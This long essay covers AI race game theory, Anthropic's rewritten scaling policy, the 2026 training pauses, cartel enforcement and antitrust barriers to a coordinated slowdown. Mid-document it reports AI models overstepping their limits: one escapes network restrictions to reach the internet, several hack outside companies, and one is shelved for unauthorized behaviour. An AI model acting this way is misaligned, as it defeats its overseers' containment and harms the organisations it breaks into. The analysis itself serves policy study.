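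Less expectedly, teams in the model were always safest when they knew nothing about their own or their rivals' capability. A team that knows it is weak has a reason to gamble, and a team that knows a rival is close behind has a reason to cut safety to stay ahead. More competitors usually make the race more dangerous, but they can make it safer when teams know only their own capability and skill matters a lot. In that case only weak teams take risks, and a weak team is less likely to win against many others. With the maximum capability at 5 and enmity at 0.5, going from two teams to five lowers the risk from 3% to about 1.3%.

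In Armstrong and colleagues' model, teams choose once and can't respond to what the others do. Information lets them see how close the race is, but they can't use it to hold a rival to a promise. Teams that can react to each other can use it that way, so this result is a weaker argument against making AI companies more transparent than it first seems.

### When companies meet again

In a repeated version of the example, the two companies with a 20% risk face the same choice every year, and a disaster costs them only that year's earnings. Each company holds back as long as the other does, and races forever once the other has raced. Game theorists use *R* for the reward of mutual restraint (100 here), *T* for the temptation to race alone (112) and *P* for the punishment of mutual racing (64). The weight a company puts on next year's earnings compared with this year's is *δ*.

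A company that keeps to restraint earns *R* every year, which is worth *R*/(1 − *δ*) in total. A company that breaks it earns *T* once and *P* in every later year, worth *T* + *δP*/(1 − *δ*). Restraint is at least as good if:

*δ* ≥ (*T* − *R*)/(*T* − *P*)

Here that is 12/48, or 0.25. A company gains 12 by cheating and loses 36 in each year that follows, so only a very short-sighted company would cheat. Slow detection makes restraint harder. If the rival takes two years to notice, the cheating company collects 112 twice before the punishment begins, and the required weight rises to 0.5.

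This works only if the rival can still retaliate. The weight *δ* includes the chance that there will be a next round, so if there is an 80% chance that this year settles the race, *δ* can't be higher than 0.2 and restraint fails. If one year of unanswered racing puts a company in the lead for good, it earns 112 every year instead of falling back to 64, and restraint fails however patient the company is. A developer that expects AI to improve itself rapidly may well think it is in that position.

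Han and colleagues' race model shows the same contrast. It includes developers who start out safe and then copy their rival's last move. In a short race for a large prize, these developers hold out against unsafe ones only when the risk is above 78%, the same threshold as for developers who are always safe, because by the time they react, the rival is too far ahead.

In a very long race, the income from each round matters more than the distant prize, and copying works well. If *c* is 1, *b* is 4 and nobody else detects unsafe conduct, copiers have the advantage whenever the risk is above 25%. Developers as a group would do better being safe only when the risk is above 50%, so between 25% and 50% the copiers' success leads to more caution than is good for the group.

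*Cooperating against Catastrophe* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026) models two firms that can retaliate against each other and that share the risk of a disaster. At every moment, each firm chooses how fast to advance its capability, up to a top speed of 1. Safety knowledge advances at a slower, steady rate *g*. Whenever the leading firm's capability is ahead of safety knowledge, both firms risk a disaster that permanently ends their profits. A firm's profits grow at rate *α* with its own capability and shrink at rate *β* with its rival's.

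The outcome depends on how the risk of disaster per unit of time compares with two cutoffs, (1 − *g*)(*α* − *β*) and (1 − *g*)*α*. With *g* at 0.5, *α* at 2 and *β* at 1, these are 0.5 and 1:

- Below 0.5, both firms earn more by racing together than by pacing together, so they have nothing to agree on.
- Between 0.5 and 1, racing and pacing are both stable. Each firm races if it expects the other to race, as in an assurance game.
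- Above 1, pacing is stable and constant racing is not. A leader gains by slowing down for a while even if its rival never does.

Faster safety research lowers both cutoffs, which makes pacing easier to sustain, though in the middle range the firms can still get stuck in a race.

In the middle range, pacing also depends on how soon each firm can see the other's progress. If a firm can hide its internal models for long enough, it builds a lead its rival can't close, and pacing breaks down. Fudenberg and Koh therefore favour outside evaluators who report on models before release. This is consistent with the finding that knowledge makes a race more dangerous. Learning that a rival is close behind tempts a company to hurry, but a pause depends far more on companies learning quickly that a rival has broken the agreement, so that they can respond.

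### What the models leave out

All the payoffs above belong to the developers. Fudenberg and Koh acknowledge that firms would find it easier to pace if they took social losses into account. Leaving out the effects on outsiders matters most for the claim that racing is beneficial at low risk. Suppose that in the race with *s* at 1.5, a disaster does outsiders harm equal to nine times the value of the prize. Safe development then makes everyone together better off once the risk exceeds 3.3%, rather than 33%. Outsiders would also gain from getting useful AI sooner, which raises the threshold, but it would still be very low for a disaster that kills a large part of humanity. It could therefore be worth suppressing much of the innovation that the sanctions models treat as a loss.

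Restraint can benefit developers even if they count only their own losses. Gan (2026), in *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI*, modelled three labs that each take account of only a third of the danger their own speed adds. He assumed a 75% risk of catastrophe when all three race, a figure he took from a scenario and did not estimate. In the model, racing labs take 18 months to get from AI that automates coding to AI that outperforms top experts. A common speed rule chosen to maximise the labs' joint profits would extend this to 69 months and cut the risk to 6%. If the risk from racing is 25%, the rule cuts it to about 4%.

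In Gan's model, if one lab adopts the slow pace alone, the other two partly slow down and the risk falls from 75% to 57%, about a quarter of the improvement from the common rule. One lab's restraint therefore helps a little, whereas under the displacement argument it would do harm. The results differ because all three labs in the model are equally careful, so the pause can't put a reckless one in the lead.

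That is a common simplification. *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025) likewise has two identical players, and neither can improve safety by spending more on it. Real competitors probably also differ in how they make decisions. *Humans Are More Diverse* (2026) describes an experiment with a similar race where unsafe companies again move at 1.5 times the speed of safe ones. People's strategies varied more than those of leading language models, which tended towards extremes.

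Nobody has measured the risk of disaster or the speed gained by cutting safety, the two numbers that matter most, so developers have to act on their beliefs about them, which differ. In the race with *s* at 1.5, a developer that puts the risk at 5% thinks everyone in the race gains from speed, while one that puts it at 50% sees a prisoner's dilemma.

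## What have developers done when safety called for stopping?

The displacement argument assumes that careful developers stop voluntarily when safety requires it. Anthropic is the natural company to test this on because it has had a reputation as the most cautious frontier developer for most of its existence, and in 2023 it promised in writing to pause if its safeguards fell behind its models.

### A promise with exceptions

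Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, first published in September 2023, defined AI Safety Levels, sets of safeguards that grew stricter as models grew more capable. If a model was about to need safeguards that Anthropic had not yet built, the company promised to stop training or hold back the release until it had built them.

Anthropic's policy had an exception from the start, and *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0*, an analysis by Williams and Freund on the blog of the research organisation GovAI, traces how it grew. The 2023 version covered only an "extreme emergency", such as a clearly bad actor scaling up so recklessly that a global catastrophe was imminent. In October 2024 Anthropic widened the exception to cover ordinary competitors, even when no catastrophe was imminent. If another developer passed one of Anthropic's danger thresholds without equivalent safeguards, or was about to, Anthropic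 might lower its own safeguards. It would then acknowledge the overall risk and press the US government to regulate.

Anthropic loosened other parts of the policy too. In 2023 it had promised to define the fourth safety level by the time it reached the third. When it released Claude Opus 4 with third-level safeguards in May 2025, it had still not fully defined the fourth, according to Obsolete's *Anthropic is Quietly Backpedalling on its Safety Commitments*. Anthropic replied that its October 2024 revision had already changed how the levels worked. In May 2025 it also narrowed the list of attackers that third-level security had to withstand, leaving out sophisticated insiders, because it judged that models at that level didn't warrant the extra protection.

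On 24 February 2026 Anthropic rewrote the whole policy and dropped the promise to pause. Anthropic (2026) gave several reasons for the change. It said its tests often couldn't show whether a model had passed a threshold, which made it hard to persuade anyone else to act. It also said that the political climate had turned against regulation, and that a single company might find it impossible to build the safeguards for the highest levels. It cited a report by the research institute RAND, which found that security against the most capable state attackers was "currently not possible".

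The main reason given in Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), though, is the displacement argument: if one developer paused alone, the least careful companies would determine how fast AI advanced, and the careful ones could no longer do useful safety research. Anthropic added that this had not happened yet but looked likely enough to prepare for.

So Anthropic gave up its promise before any rival had forced it to choose between the promise and its competitive position, because it expected to face that choice later. This is a problem for the displacement argument, which depends on careful developers pausing alone. A careful developer who believes the argument won't pause alone, so it won't fall behind that way, but the world loses the pause.

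### What the new policy requires

The July 2026 version of the policy separates what Anthropic will do regardless of its competitors from what it recommends for the whole industry. For example, Anthropic promises to keep its existing protections against chemical and biological weapons, but it now only recommends protection against theft by the most capable states.

An appendix adds three commitments that depend on competitors. The first two concern "highly capable" models, meaning those that cross Anthropic's threshold for automating AI research.

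| Situation | What Anthropic must do |
|---|---|
| It has such a model or will very soon, and has clear evidence that no competitor will soon have one | Delay development and release as needed until it can make a strong argument that catastrophic risk is contained, or until it no longer believes it has a significant lead |
| It has strong evidence that every competitor with such a model, or about to have one, can make a strong argument that catastrophic risk is contained | Match or exceed those competitors' overall safety, and delay development and release as needed until it does |
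| It has strong evidence that a competitor has a significantly better safeguard, which Anthropic could copy at similar or lower cost | Make a significant effort to match it, without necessarily delaying anything |

The table omits the most likely situation. Suppose three companies are close to the threshold and Anthropic can't vouch for one of them. Neither commitment to delay then applies, because Anthropic isn't clearly ahead and lacks strong evidence that all its competitors are safe. The commitment that depends on a clear lead would seldom apply anyway. WPXI's *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns*, an Associated Press report, gives Amodei's view that American AI companies are rarely more than a few months apart. Anthropic can still choose to pause, and the policy states that it would "strongly consider" doing so in other cases, but it doesn't have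 to.

Williams and Freund point out that the rewrite also reversed Anthropic's default. Under the old policy, Anthropic started with strong safeguards and could relax them if competitors didn't match them. Under the new one, it starts with weaker future safeguards and strengthens them if competitors strengthen theirs or if it has a clear lead.

That matters if other companies copy the policy. Under the old version, two companies would both start out strict and stay that way until one saw the other fall short. With the new one, both could stay lax while waiting for strong evidence about each other, even if both would prefer to be strict. In an assurance game, the new policy therefore makes the worse outcome the default. After 2024, though, the old policy could also have broken down if one company merely believed that a competitor was about to fall short.

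### Was Anthropic right to drop the promise?

Williams and Freund disliked the rewrite at first but came to see it more favourably. They had already doubted that Anthropic would ever pause. If it had left the promise in place and then used the exception, they argued, it would have had a reason to play down how much risk its own models added. They preferred a company that was honest about its limits to one that maintained a promise it wouldn't honour. They also valued the new Risk Reports, which cover some models that Anthropic uses only internally. In these reports, Anthropic must explain every three to six months why it thinks the benefits of its models justify the risks.

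They still thought the change made Anthropic more likely to release a model with unacceptable risks. They reasoned that breaking a promise to pause would have caused a scandal, but that Anthropic could admit high risk in a report and defend a release without causing one. They worried that other companies would use the change as an excuse to weaken their own rules without adding any transparency. They also argued that if the problem was that no company could realistically act alone, Anthropic should have been campaigning harder for regulation.

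Mowshowitz (thezvi), in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, agreed that openly abandoning the promise was better than quietly breaking it later. But people outside the company had relied on the promise, he wrote, and breaking it made it harder for AI companies to trust and coordinate with each other and with governments in future. He quoted Evan Hubinger of Anthropic, who had once told a critic that the conditions for a pause were "very clear". He also quoted Oliver Habryka, who runs the online forum LessWrong and recalled Anthropic employees telling him more than a dozen times that the policy bound them.

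Sam Bowman of Anthropic defended the new commitments, which he thought still had some force because they let outsiders check more of what the company did. But Mowshowitz's objection concerns what other companies will believe. A company that will hold back only if its rivals do has to judge whether it can trust their promises. Anthropic's was the most prominent promise of this kind, and it lasted less than two and a half years without ever causing a pause. Mowshowitz said he would publicly acknowledge being wrong if Anthropic ever paused for an extended period at a significant cost.

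### What happened when Anthropic crossed its threshold

The new policy was first seriously tested within nine months. Anthropic's threshold for automated AI research is met if its models could replace all its research scientists and engineers at a competitive cost. It is also met if AI progress has doubled in speed, or Anthropic expects it to, plausibly because AI is doing much of the research. Anthropic had reworded the threshold in April and again in July, explaining that the start of dramatic self-improvement had "proven difficult to operationalize".

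In early November 2026, METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, estimated that Anthropic's models were improving at well-specified tasks about twice as fast as a year earlier, and credited much of this to help from AI. On 10 November, Anthropic stated in an amended filing for its stock-market listing that it had met the threshold. It based this on what it expected from future models rather than what it had seen from current ones.

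Under the 2025 rules, roughly the same finding would have required Anthropic to have much stronger safeguards ready, pause until it did, or use its exception. Under the 2026 rules, it triggers security research, fuller records of AI development, systematic alignment tests and Risk Reports with outside review. It triggers a pause only if one of the scenarios in the appendix applies.

Three weeks after the filing, Anthropic announced that it was delaying its next model. The threshold can't have been the cause, because Anthropic had already disclosed the delay in its original filing of 26 October, according to *Same Song, New Ticker* on the engineering blog Tech Trenches. Amodei presented the measures as voluntary first steps towards the law he wanted Congress to pass.

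### Four stops in 2026

By the time of Anthropic's announcement, OpenAI had twice stopped training and once shelved a finished model.

| Company and date | What stopped | For how long | Stated reason |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, announced 18 August | Reinforcement learning on its latest models intended for release | Two weeks, though the largest planned run stayed on hold | The Hugging Face break-in, and signs that its unreleased model Astra might be a critical cyber risk |
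| OpenAI, 20 September to 1 October | Training, evaluation and tool use of its most capable models | 11 days | A model in training had reached the internet |
| OpenAI, 28 September | The release of GPT-6.1 Astra | OpenAI released a successor in November | Unauthorized behaviour by the model |
| Anthropic, announced 30 November | Pretraining of its next model | At least six weeks, until January | More time for security and alignment |

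**OpenAI's August pause** affected reinforcement learning, the stage in which a model practises tasks for rewards. According to OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026), the company used the time to harden its research systems and extend its monitoring. Smaller training runs, other research and product work continued.

Forlini (2026), in *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks*, reported that OpenAI had never before paused any development for safety reasons. The company's safety rules had committed it to pausing if a model reached the critical level, so it kept, at least in part, the sort of promise that Anthropic had abandoned six months earlier. AI News reported that OpenAI had also reserved the right to adjust its requirements if a competitor released a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. It didn't invoke this exception in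 August, although it was already rewriting the rules.

Anthropic has a reputation for being more cautious than OpenAI, but it carried on when OpenAI stopped. Four days before OpenAI's announcement, Anthropic had published a 186-page report arguing that its most capable models didn't require a pause if it followed the report's safeguards, according to Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff*.

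OpenAI wrote of "great cost and delays to frontier research" but gave no total. It estimated that the new monitoring used about 20% as much computing power as the model activity it monitored. Experts told Forlini that the computing power for investigating the break-in had probably cost between $4 million and $15 million, which doesn't include the value of delayed research. But Andrew Freedman, who heads the AI safety non-profit Fathom, told Axios that more of OpenAI's researchers would have left without a pause, and several senior safety staff had already gone.

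**The September pause** was shorter and broader. On 20 September, a model that was supposed to use a stored copy of the web found a gap in OpenAI's network restrictions and reached a public chatbot. IANS's *OpenAI pauses training, evaluation of top AI models* reports that OpenAI stopped that training run, then extended the halt to its other most capable models. OpenAI would lift the halt only after confirming that it had closed the gap and carrying out more simulated attacks on the system. It also decided never to resume training the model involved.

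OpenAI had kept a few connections open for tasks such as logging and authentication. During the pause, its testing agents found weaknesses in almost all the services involved, according to Business Standard's *OpenAI resumes training AI, blocks internet access over security risks*. By the time training restarted on 1 October, OpenAI had cut its frontier training runs off from the internet altogether.

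Anthropic released Claude Opus 5.5 on 22 September, two days after the breakout. OpenAI later wrote that stopping had put it at a competitive disadvantage and that it could not tell whether other companies were keeping comparable standards, according to InfoCom's *Η OpenAI προτείνει όρια και δικλίδες ασφαλείας για την υπερνοημοσύνη* (2026).

OpenAI never released GPT-6.1 Astra to the public. KTVU's *Anthropic CEO announces delay in training company's latest AI model* reports that OpenAI halted the rollout on 28 September after its own researchers raised safety concerns. The company said it had to weigh the model's capability against its unauthorized behaviour. GPT-6.2 Astra arrived in November, according to Mowshowitz's newsletter. OpenAI therefore lost a month or two of sales from a new model but didn't leave the market to its competitors for long.

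Scripps News' *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety* distinguishes several measures in Anthropic's November announcement that some news reports conflated. Anthropic postponed pretraining, the first and largest stage of training, from November to January. It also paused the general release of new frontier models until it had better filters for detecting misuse. Amodei described the pretraining delay as a precaution, not a response to any incident, and was prepared to extend it.

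Anthropic had already moved dozens of technical staff from building models to safety and security, and was moving more than 100 others, according to *Anthropic hits pause on the release of its next AI model* (Nolan, 2026). For 14 days after training a model that advances the frontier, it would not use that model for research on more capable ones, except for safety work.

Anthropic's existing products were not affected. It had released Claude Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2 on 9 November, ten days before its shares began trading. Google also released four Gemini 4 models between mid-October and 18 November, according to Freedom Bunker's *Skynet With A Press Office* (2026).

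### Did investors reward Anthropic for waiting?

Anthropic's shares closed 15.9% higher on the day Amodei announced the delay. Investors may have been rewarding the company for caution, though there are several other explanations. A reward for caution would be encouraging, because commercial pressure is one of the main reasons to expect companies not to pause.

MSCI, which compiles stock indexes, added Anthropic to its global indexes at the close of trading that day. Asianet Newsable's *Anthropic To Join MSCI Large Cap And FTSE Global Indexes* explains that funds tracking an index have to buy the shares in it. The German market commentary *Anthropic Aktie Prognose* (2026) also mentions speculation about strong November revenue and reports of a forthcoming Anthropic announcement on encryption. The shares were already volatile before Amodei's essay came out. They had fallen to $73.85 on 25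 November, then risen 24% to close at $91.88 two days later.

Anyone who had read the October filing already knew about the delay, because Anthropic listed it there among the risks to investors. The rise therefore can't show that investors like pauses, though it does suggest they didn't expect six weeks to do the company much harm.

In the summer of 2022, Anthropic had finished training the first Claude but decided not to release it, partly to avoid setting off an AI race. About three months later OpenAI released ChatGPT, and the race began anyway. TIME's *Inside Anthropic* estimates that holding Claude back probably cost Anthropic billions of dollars. Anthropic's CEO, Dario Amodei, suspected the decision had been right but called it "not totally clear-cut".

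That is the clearest case on record of displacement, in which one company waited and another took the market. But it didn't permanently settle who would lead, since Anthropic, the company that waited, had one of the most capable models available by 2024.

### Google, Meta and SpaceXAI

Of the four companies whose models broke into real systems, only OpenAI has announced a training pause in response. Anthropic reported on 30 July that its models had hacked three organisations. Meta disclosed on 5 August that its Muse model had hacked another company during a security test. Google disclosed on 18 September, only after an inquiry from the *Wall Street Journal*, that Gemini had broken into three companies in May.

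OpenAI had the strongest reason to stop. Its models exploited a software flaw to escape a closed environment. Anthropic and Meta said their models had internet access because of mistakes in setting up the tests, which a company can fix without stopping training. Still, Hassabis, Musk and Meta's chief scientist have so far backed pacing mostly in words. All three companies signed the White House's voluntary accord.

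### How well companies keep easier promises

Companies seldom have to decide whether to pause, so their record on less demanding promises is useful too. *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?* (Wang, Huang et al., 2025) scored 16 companies on eight commitments they had made to the White House in 2023, including testing models before release, protecting model weights and reporting publicly on what models can do. It broke each commitment into detailed criteria and based the scores on what the companies had publicly disclosed.

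OpenAI scored highest, at 83%, and the average was a little over half. The companies did worst on protecting model weights, where the average was 17% and 11 of the 16 scored zero. The scores measure only disclosure, so a zero means that outsiders couldn't confirm that the company had kept its word. The company may still have had security measures, since companies have good reasons to keep those details private.

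The scores probably overstate how well the companies would comply with a pause. None of the eight commitments required anyone to stop developing a model, and most were a small burden compared with losing weeks of training. Companies can also do less than they promised. In September 2026 Altman promised outside evaluators "employee-like access", but researchers interviewed for Boise State Public Radio's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) said the programme OpenAI launched in November fell far short of that.

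### Pauses that companies end themselves

OpenAI's two training pauses are the best evidence that a frontier developer will stop without being forced to. OpenAI gave up time on its most important models while Anthropic kept releasing new ones, which a company in a pure prisoner's dilemma wouldn't do.

OpenAI probably stopped because it bore much of the risk itself. Its own models had escaped, and it could have lost customers, staff and the government's trust after another break-in. As in the two-company game, it would have had much less reason to stop if the danger had fallen mostly on the public.

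The pauses were also short compared with the average American lead over China of about seven months. OpenAI's two pauses totaled 25 days, not counting the large run that stayed on hold. Anthropic's delay has lasted six weeks so far, which is also too short to meet Mowshowitz's test. The delay matters more in the closer race between American companies, which is why Amodei called it substantial.

Each company also decided for itself when to start again. OpenAI named specific conditions in September, which an outsider with access could in principle have checked. Anthropic's delay will end when the company is satisfied with its progress. Tech Trenches objected that nobody outside Anthropic had seen the original start date or would see the new one.

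There is also no sign that one company's pause led another to stop, though rivals had little chance to respond. OpenAI disclosed its two-week August pause after it had ended, and news of the September pause broke only days before training resumed. Anthropic disclosed its delay in advance, in the October filing, but OpenAI and Google both still released new frontier models in November.

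## Can companies hold one another to a slowdown?

OpenAI and Anthropic each paused in 2026, and no rival joined either pause. A contract could commit several companies to pause together. Competitors who agree to limit what they produce are a cartel, and economists know a good deal about cartels, mostly from studying how to break them up.

### A slowdown as a cartel

An agreement among AI companies to slow down creates the same temptations as a cartel. Cartel members restrict output to raise prices, but each then wants to sell a little more than it agreed to, and companies outside the cartel enjoy the high price without restricting anything. Similarly, an AI company that secretly keeps up its old pace pulls ahead of its partners in capability, and a developer that never joined catches up with all of them.

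The economist George Stigler, in *A Theory of Oligopoly* (1964), treated enforcing a cartel agreement as a problem of information. A member that can secretly break the agreement earns more by doing so, so the others must be able to detect it. Detection is the main difficulty, because once rivals see a price cut they match it, and the cut is no longer profitable. Stigler argued that members who are slow to detect cheating can still preserve the cartel by setting the price only slightly above the competitive level, which leaves little to gain by cheating, or by limiting the agreement to sales they can observe.

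AI companies could agree to a slowdown so mild that none of them would gain much by breaking it. They could also limit only what rivals can see, such as releases, while continuing training and internal use.

Cartel members usually catch a cheat by noticing that customers are moving to it. Stigler calculated that if each customer has a 1% chance of revealing a secret discount, a company that offers it to 100 customers has a 63% chance of being exposed. With 1,000 customers, exposure is almost certain. A developer can break a slowdown without involving customers, by training a stronger model and using it internally to build the next one. It wins no extra business until it releases something. Its staff could still expose it, but fewer of them need to know as AI does more of the work.

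A slowdown is easier for companies to enforce on one another because there are few frontier developers. In Stigler's model of collusion, a company that cheats gains roughly in proportion to its number of rivals, because it can take a few customers from each before any of them becomes suspicious.

Cartels survive for five to seven years on average, according to Levenstein and Suslow's encyclopedia entry on cartels, though many collapse within a year or two and some last more than a decade. Five years would be enough for most pacing proposals, but rapid growth and unexpected shocks tend to undermine cartels, and both are common in the AI industry. *What Determines Cartel Success?* (Levenstein and Suslow, 2006) found that cheating breaks up cartels only occasionally, and that new entrants and changing conditions are bigger problems.

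If American companies agreed to slow down, Chinese companies would be the most obvious new competitors. Alaga and Schuett played down this worry in 2023, partly because they thought Chinese companies feared the Communist Party's reaction and had little incentive to build frontier language models. Moonshot and Z.ai have since shown that Chinese companies are willing to build them.

Punishing cheats is also difficult. *Breaking Up Is Hard to Do* (2011) found that cartels that retaliated against suspected cheats were more likely to fall apart, perhaps because they were already in trouble. Cartels with a plan for compensating members when demand shifted were less likely to fall apart. AI companies have a particular reason not to retaliate by racing again, because that would bring back the danger they agreed to avoid. A cartel's price war, by contrast, costs its members money but benefits customers.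 A milder rule might hold up better, such as requiring a developer whose model exceeded an agreed limit to wait longer before training its next one.

### The chemical industry's pact without penalties

Much of the best evidence on industry pacts without penalties comes from American chemical manufacturers. In 1984 an accident at a Union Carbide plant in Bhopal, India, killed thousands of people and damaged the whole industry's reputation. In 1980, 30% of the public had a favourable opinion of the industry, but by 1990 only 14% did. In 1989 the industry's main trade association created a programme called Responsible Care and required its members to join.

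*Industry Self-Regulation Without Sanctions* (King and Lenox, 2000) describes how the chemical industry's Responsible Care programme worked. Its six codes set out more than 100 management practices, but no results that a company had to achieve. For instance, members had to keep reducing waste, but decided for themselves how much and by what means. Each company graded its own progress once a year and sent the trade association a report signed by its chief executive. The programme required no outside checks. The association could expel a member that persistently ignored the codes, but had never done so. One of its board members called the approach a "velvet glove, but no iron fist".

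King and Lenox studied 3,606 plants belonging to about 1,500 companies between 1987 and 1996 to see whether the programme reduced pollution. The number of companies in the programme grew from 130 in 1990 to 160 in 1996. King and Lenox weighted each plant's emissions of 246 chemicals by toxicity, then compared the result with what they would expect from a plant of its size in the same industry.

Companies that polluted more than expected were more likely to be members. After joining, members improved more slowly than non-members, but this result lost statistical significance when King and Lenox controlled for fixed differences between companies, a test that relies on the few companies that joined or left during the period. Members may also have reported their emissions more carefully, which would have made them look dirtier. So the data provide no evidence that the programme cut members' emissions,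 but they don't firmly show that it made things worse.

The industry cut its toxicity-weighted emissions by nearly half over the decade. Only non-members sped up their cuts after 1990, and King and Lenox suggest that the programme may have shifted public attention to the companies outside it.

In Responsible Care, the chemical industry's voluntary safety and environmental program, the dirtier companies were the most eager to join. This is the opposite of the pattern in the displacement argument, where careful companies join a pause and careless ones stay out. A pact that has few requirements and improves its members' image attracts companies that need a better one, so a long list of signatories is weak evidence of restraint.

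From 2005, members had to be certified by an outside body. *Third-Party Certification and the Effectiveness of Voluntary Pollution Abatement Programs* (Vidovic, Delgado and Khanna, 2019) compared 821 plants inside and outside the programme and found that certification had no discernible effect on emissions. *The effects of third party certification on voluntary self-regulation of accidents* (Li, Khanna and Vidovic, 2018) found no significant effect on accidents at 1,136 facilities. One possible reason is that the original codes set no emissions level, so a company could follow such rules perfectly and still pollute as much as before.

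The programme's best results are also in preventing accidents. Other economists estimated that from 1988 to 2001, membership prevented between 0.7 and 3 accidents a year per 100 plants, depending on the method. Accidents are expensive for the company that has them, so members had their own reasons to follow good advice.

King and Lenox contrast Responsible Care with the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations, the American nuclear industry's safety body, which one detailed study credited with greatly reducing the risk of accidents. The institute had fewer members, regulation limited competition between them, and it could call on a government regulator. It twice passed its own assessment to the Nuclear Regulatory Commission, which ordered a shutdown in one case. King later argued, in *The Promise and Peril of Industry Self-Regulation?* from the Tuck School of Business, that effective programmes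 need impartial checks on compliance and either pressure from campaigning organisations or the threat of regulation.

Frontier AI developers are few, like the nuclear operators, but they compete fiercely and have no equivalent regulator.

### Coordinated pausing, step by step

Alaga and Schuett designed their 2023 scheme, coordinated pausing, specifically for AI companies. A dangerous result in one company's tests would stop work at all of them. By December 2026 parts of it existed:

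1. Developers or outside evaluators test frontier models for dangerous capabilities, such as finding software vulnerabilities. The leading companies already do this, though each sets its own thresholds.
2. If a model fails, its developer stops training and releasing it and similar models, restricts access to similar ones already on the market, and stops publishing related research. OpenAI's two training pauses covered part of this.
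3. The other developers learn of the failure and pause work on similar models too. No such arrangement is in operation.
4. The developer contains the model, finds out why it failed and adds safeguards. OpenAI did much of this in September.
5. Work resumes once the model meets a safety threshold, which might be stricter than the one that triggered the pause. In 2026 each company decided for itself when it was ready.

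The missing third step would turn one company's pause into a joint one, but it is also the hardest to define. Alaga and Schuett do not specify what makes two models "similar", and a rival that wanted to continue would have a strong incentive to claim that its model was different.

They describe four versions of the scheme, which differ mainly in who enforces it.

| Version | Who checks | What a company risks by not pausing | Position in December 2026 |
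|---|---|---|---|
| Voluntary pausing | The public, helped by whistleblowers | Bad publicity | In partial use |
| Pausing agreement | The other developers | Penalties set by contract | No public agreement |
| Mutual auditor | One auditor that tests everyone's models | Breach of its contract with the auditor | Evaluators have some access but can't order a pause |
| Legal duty | A regulator | Fines | No US federal law |

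Alaga and Schuett considered voluntary pausing the worst of the four options and wanted pausing to become a legal duty eventually. In the meantime they favoured the mutual auditor, which could warn every company without the companies having to talk to each other and would decide when they could restart. A developer could still break its contract and pay the penalty, so they suggested tying penalties to revenue to make this too expensive. They also foresaw abuse. A leading company could trigger a false alarm to hold back its rivals, and if there were several auditors, a company that was behind could do the same to catch up.

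The evaluators now working with AI companies are far from able to hold them to a slowdown. Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, cites the objection that Anthropic could take away any authority the evaluator METR has over it. He likens embedded evaluators to Arthur Andersen, the accounting firm that audited Enron before its collapse.

### The antitrust obstacle

Penalties that would make companies keep to a pact also increase its legal risk. King and Lenox partly attribute the chemical association's weak control over its members to antitrust rules. Antitrust risk is also why Alaga and Schuett advise AI companies not to retaliate against developers that refuse to take part.

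Section 1 of the Sherman Act, the main American antitrust law, forbids agreements "in restraint of trade". Courts treat some of these, including price fixing and bare limits on output, as illegal whatever their effects. They judge others under the "rule of reason", weighing the benefits to competition against the harm. The law firm Holland & Knight warns that a court could regard a pacing agreement as a limit on output. If the court found that restricting output was the agreement's only purpose, it would probably reject any safety argument for it.

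Safety arguments have failed under the rule of reason too. In 1978 the US Supreme Court ruled against a society of engineers that had banned competitive bidding among its members. The society had argued that low bids would lead to dangerous work. European law also prohibits agreements that restrict competition.

Holland & Knight expects courts to treat companies more favorably if they invest jointly in safety research while each sets its own timetable. The National Cooperative Research and Production Act gives joint research ventures some protection. Courts must judge them under the rule of reason, and ventures that notify the government are liable only for actual damages instead of triple damages. A promise by each company to slow its own development would be much harder to bring under that law.

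On 18 September 2026, six days after Amodei's first pacing essay, four people who pay for ChatGPT, Claude, Grok or Gemini filed a proposed class action against OpenAI, Anthropic, SpaceXAI and Google in federal court in California. They allege that the companies agreed to slow down and that this reduces the value of their subscriptions, as Huamani (2026) reports in *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement*. Their main evidence is that Altman, Musk and Hassabis publicly backed Amodei's proposals on the day he published them. They also cite the July employee statement.

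The plaintiffs object to competitors deciding "among themselves that competition is too dangerous", in the words of the complaint quoted in CBS News' *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal deal*. They accept that each company may slow down alone, and Fortune's *Lawsuit claims Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google violated antitrust laws* (2026) adds that they don't mind the companies asking the government for rules. They don't claim that AI is safe, and their lead lawyer said it "could kill us all" if private agreements between the companies controlled its safety.

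The claim that there was an agreement looks weak, because the chief executives had endorsed slowing down without settling by how much. A pacing agreement with limits and penalties would give plaintiffs much better evidence.

Amodei asked the US government for a "narrow waiver for certain kinds of safety conversations" that officials wouldn't need to join. Altman replied that OpenAI didn't need to wait for an exemption before working on safety. Both can be right, because a company can test its models and delay a release on its own, but it can't negotiate a common speed limit without talking to the others. The Los Angeles Times reports that Aidan Gomez, who runs the Canadian AI company Cohere, wrote in response to Amodei's essay that a small group of companies with the same commercial interests shouldn't write the rules for AI under such a waiver.

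Alaga and Schuett point out that other industries have received antitrust exemptions on matters of public importance. They also suggest consulting regulators such as the Federal Trade Commission and the Department of Justice. With guidance from regulators, companies would know which safety talks the government considers acceptable, but private plaintiffs like the chatbot subscribers could still sue. Guidance would therefore help more with joint testing standards than with a binding slowdown.

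Companies can reduce the legal risk by making separate public commitments without discussing them with one another. Anthropic, for example, has promised to match its competitors' safety in some circumstances. But a company can withdraw such a promise whenever it likes, as Anthropic did with its earlier promise to pause.

### The White House Accord

The broadest joint commitment so far came through the government. On 29 September 2026, President Trump and executives of Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and the chipmaker Nvidia signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, the administration's new name for AI. Infosecurity Magazine's *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* sets out its four layers of oversight:

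- internal controls that monitor models during training and use, including for cyber and biological risks and for unintended access to other systems
- an internal team that checks whether those controls work and fixes problems
- an independent outside auditor or evaluator that also assesses them
- an independent committee of the company's board that receives reports from all of these

The companies also agreed to meet regularly to set safety standards.

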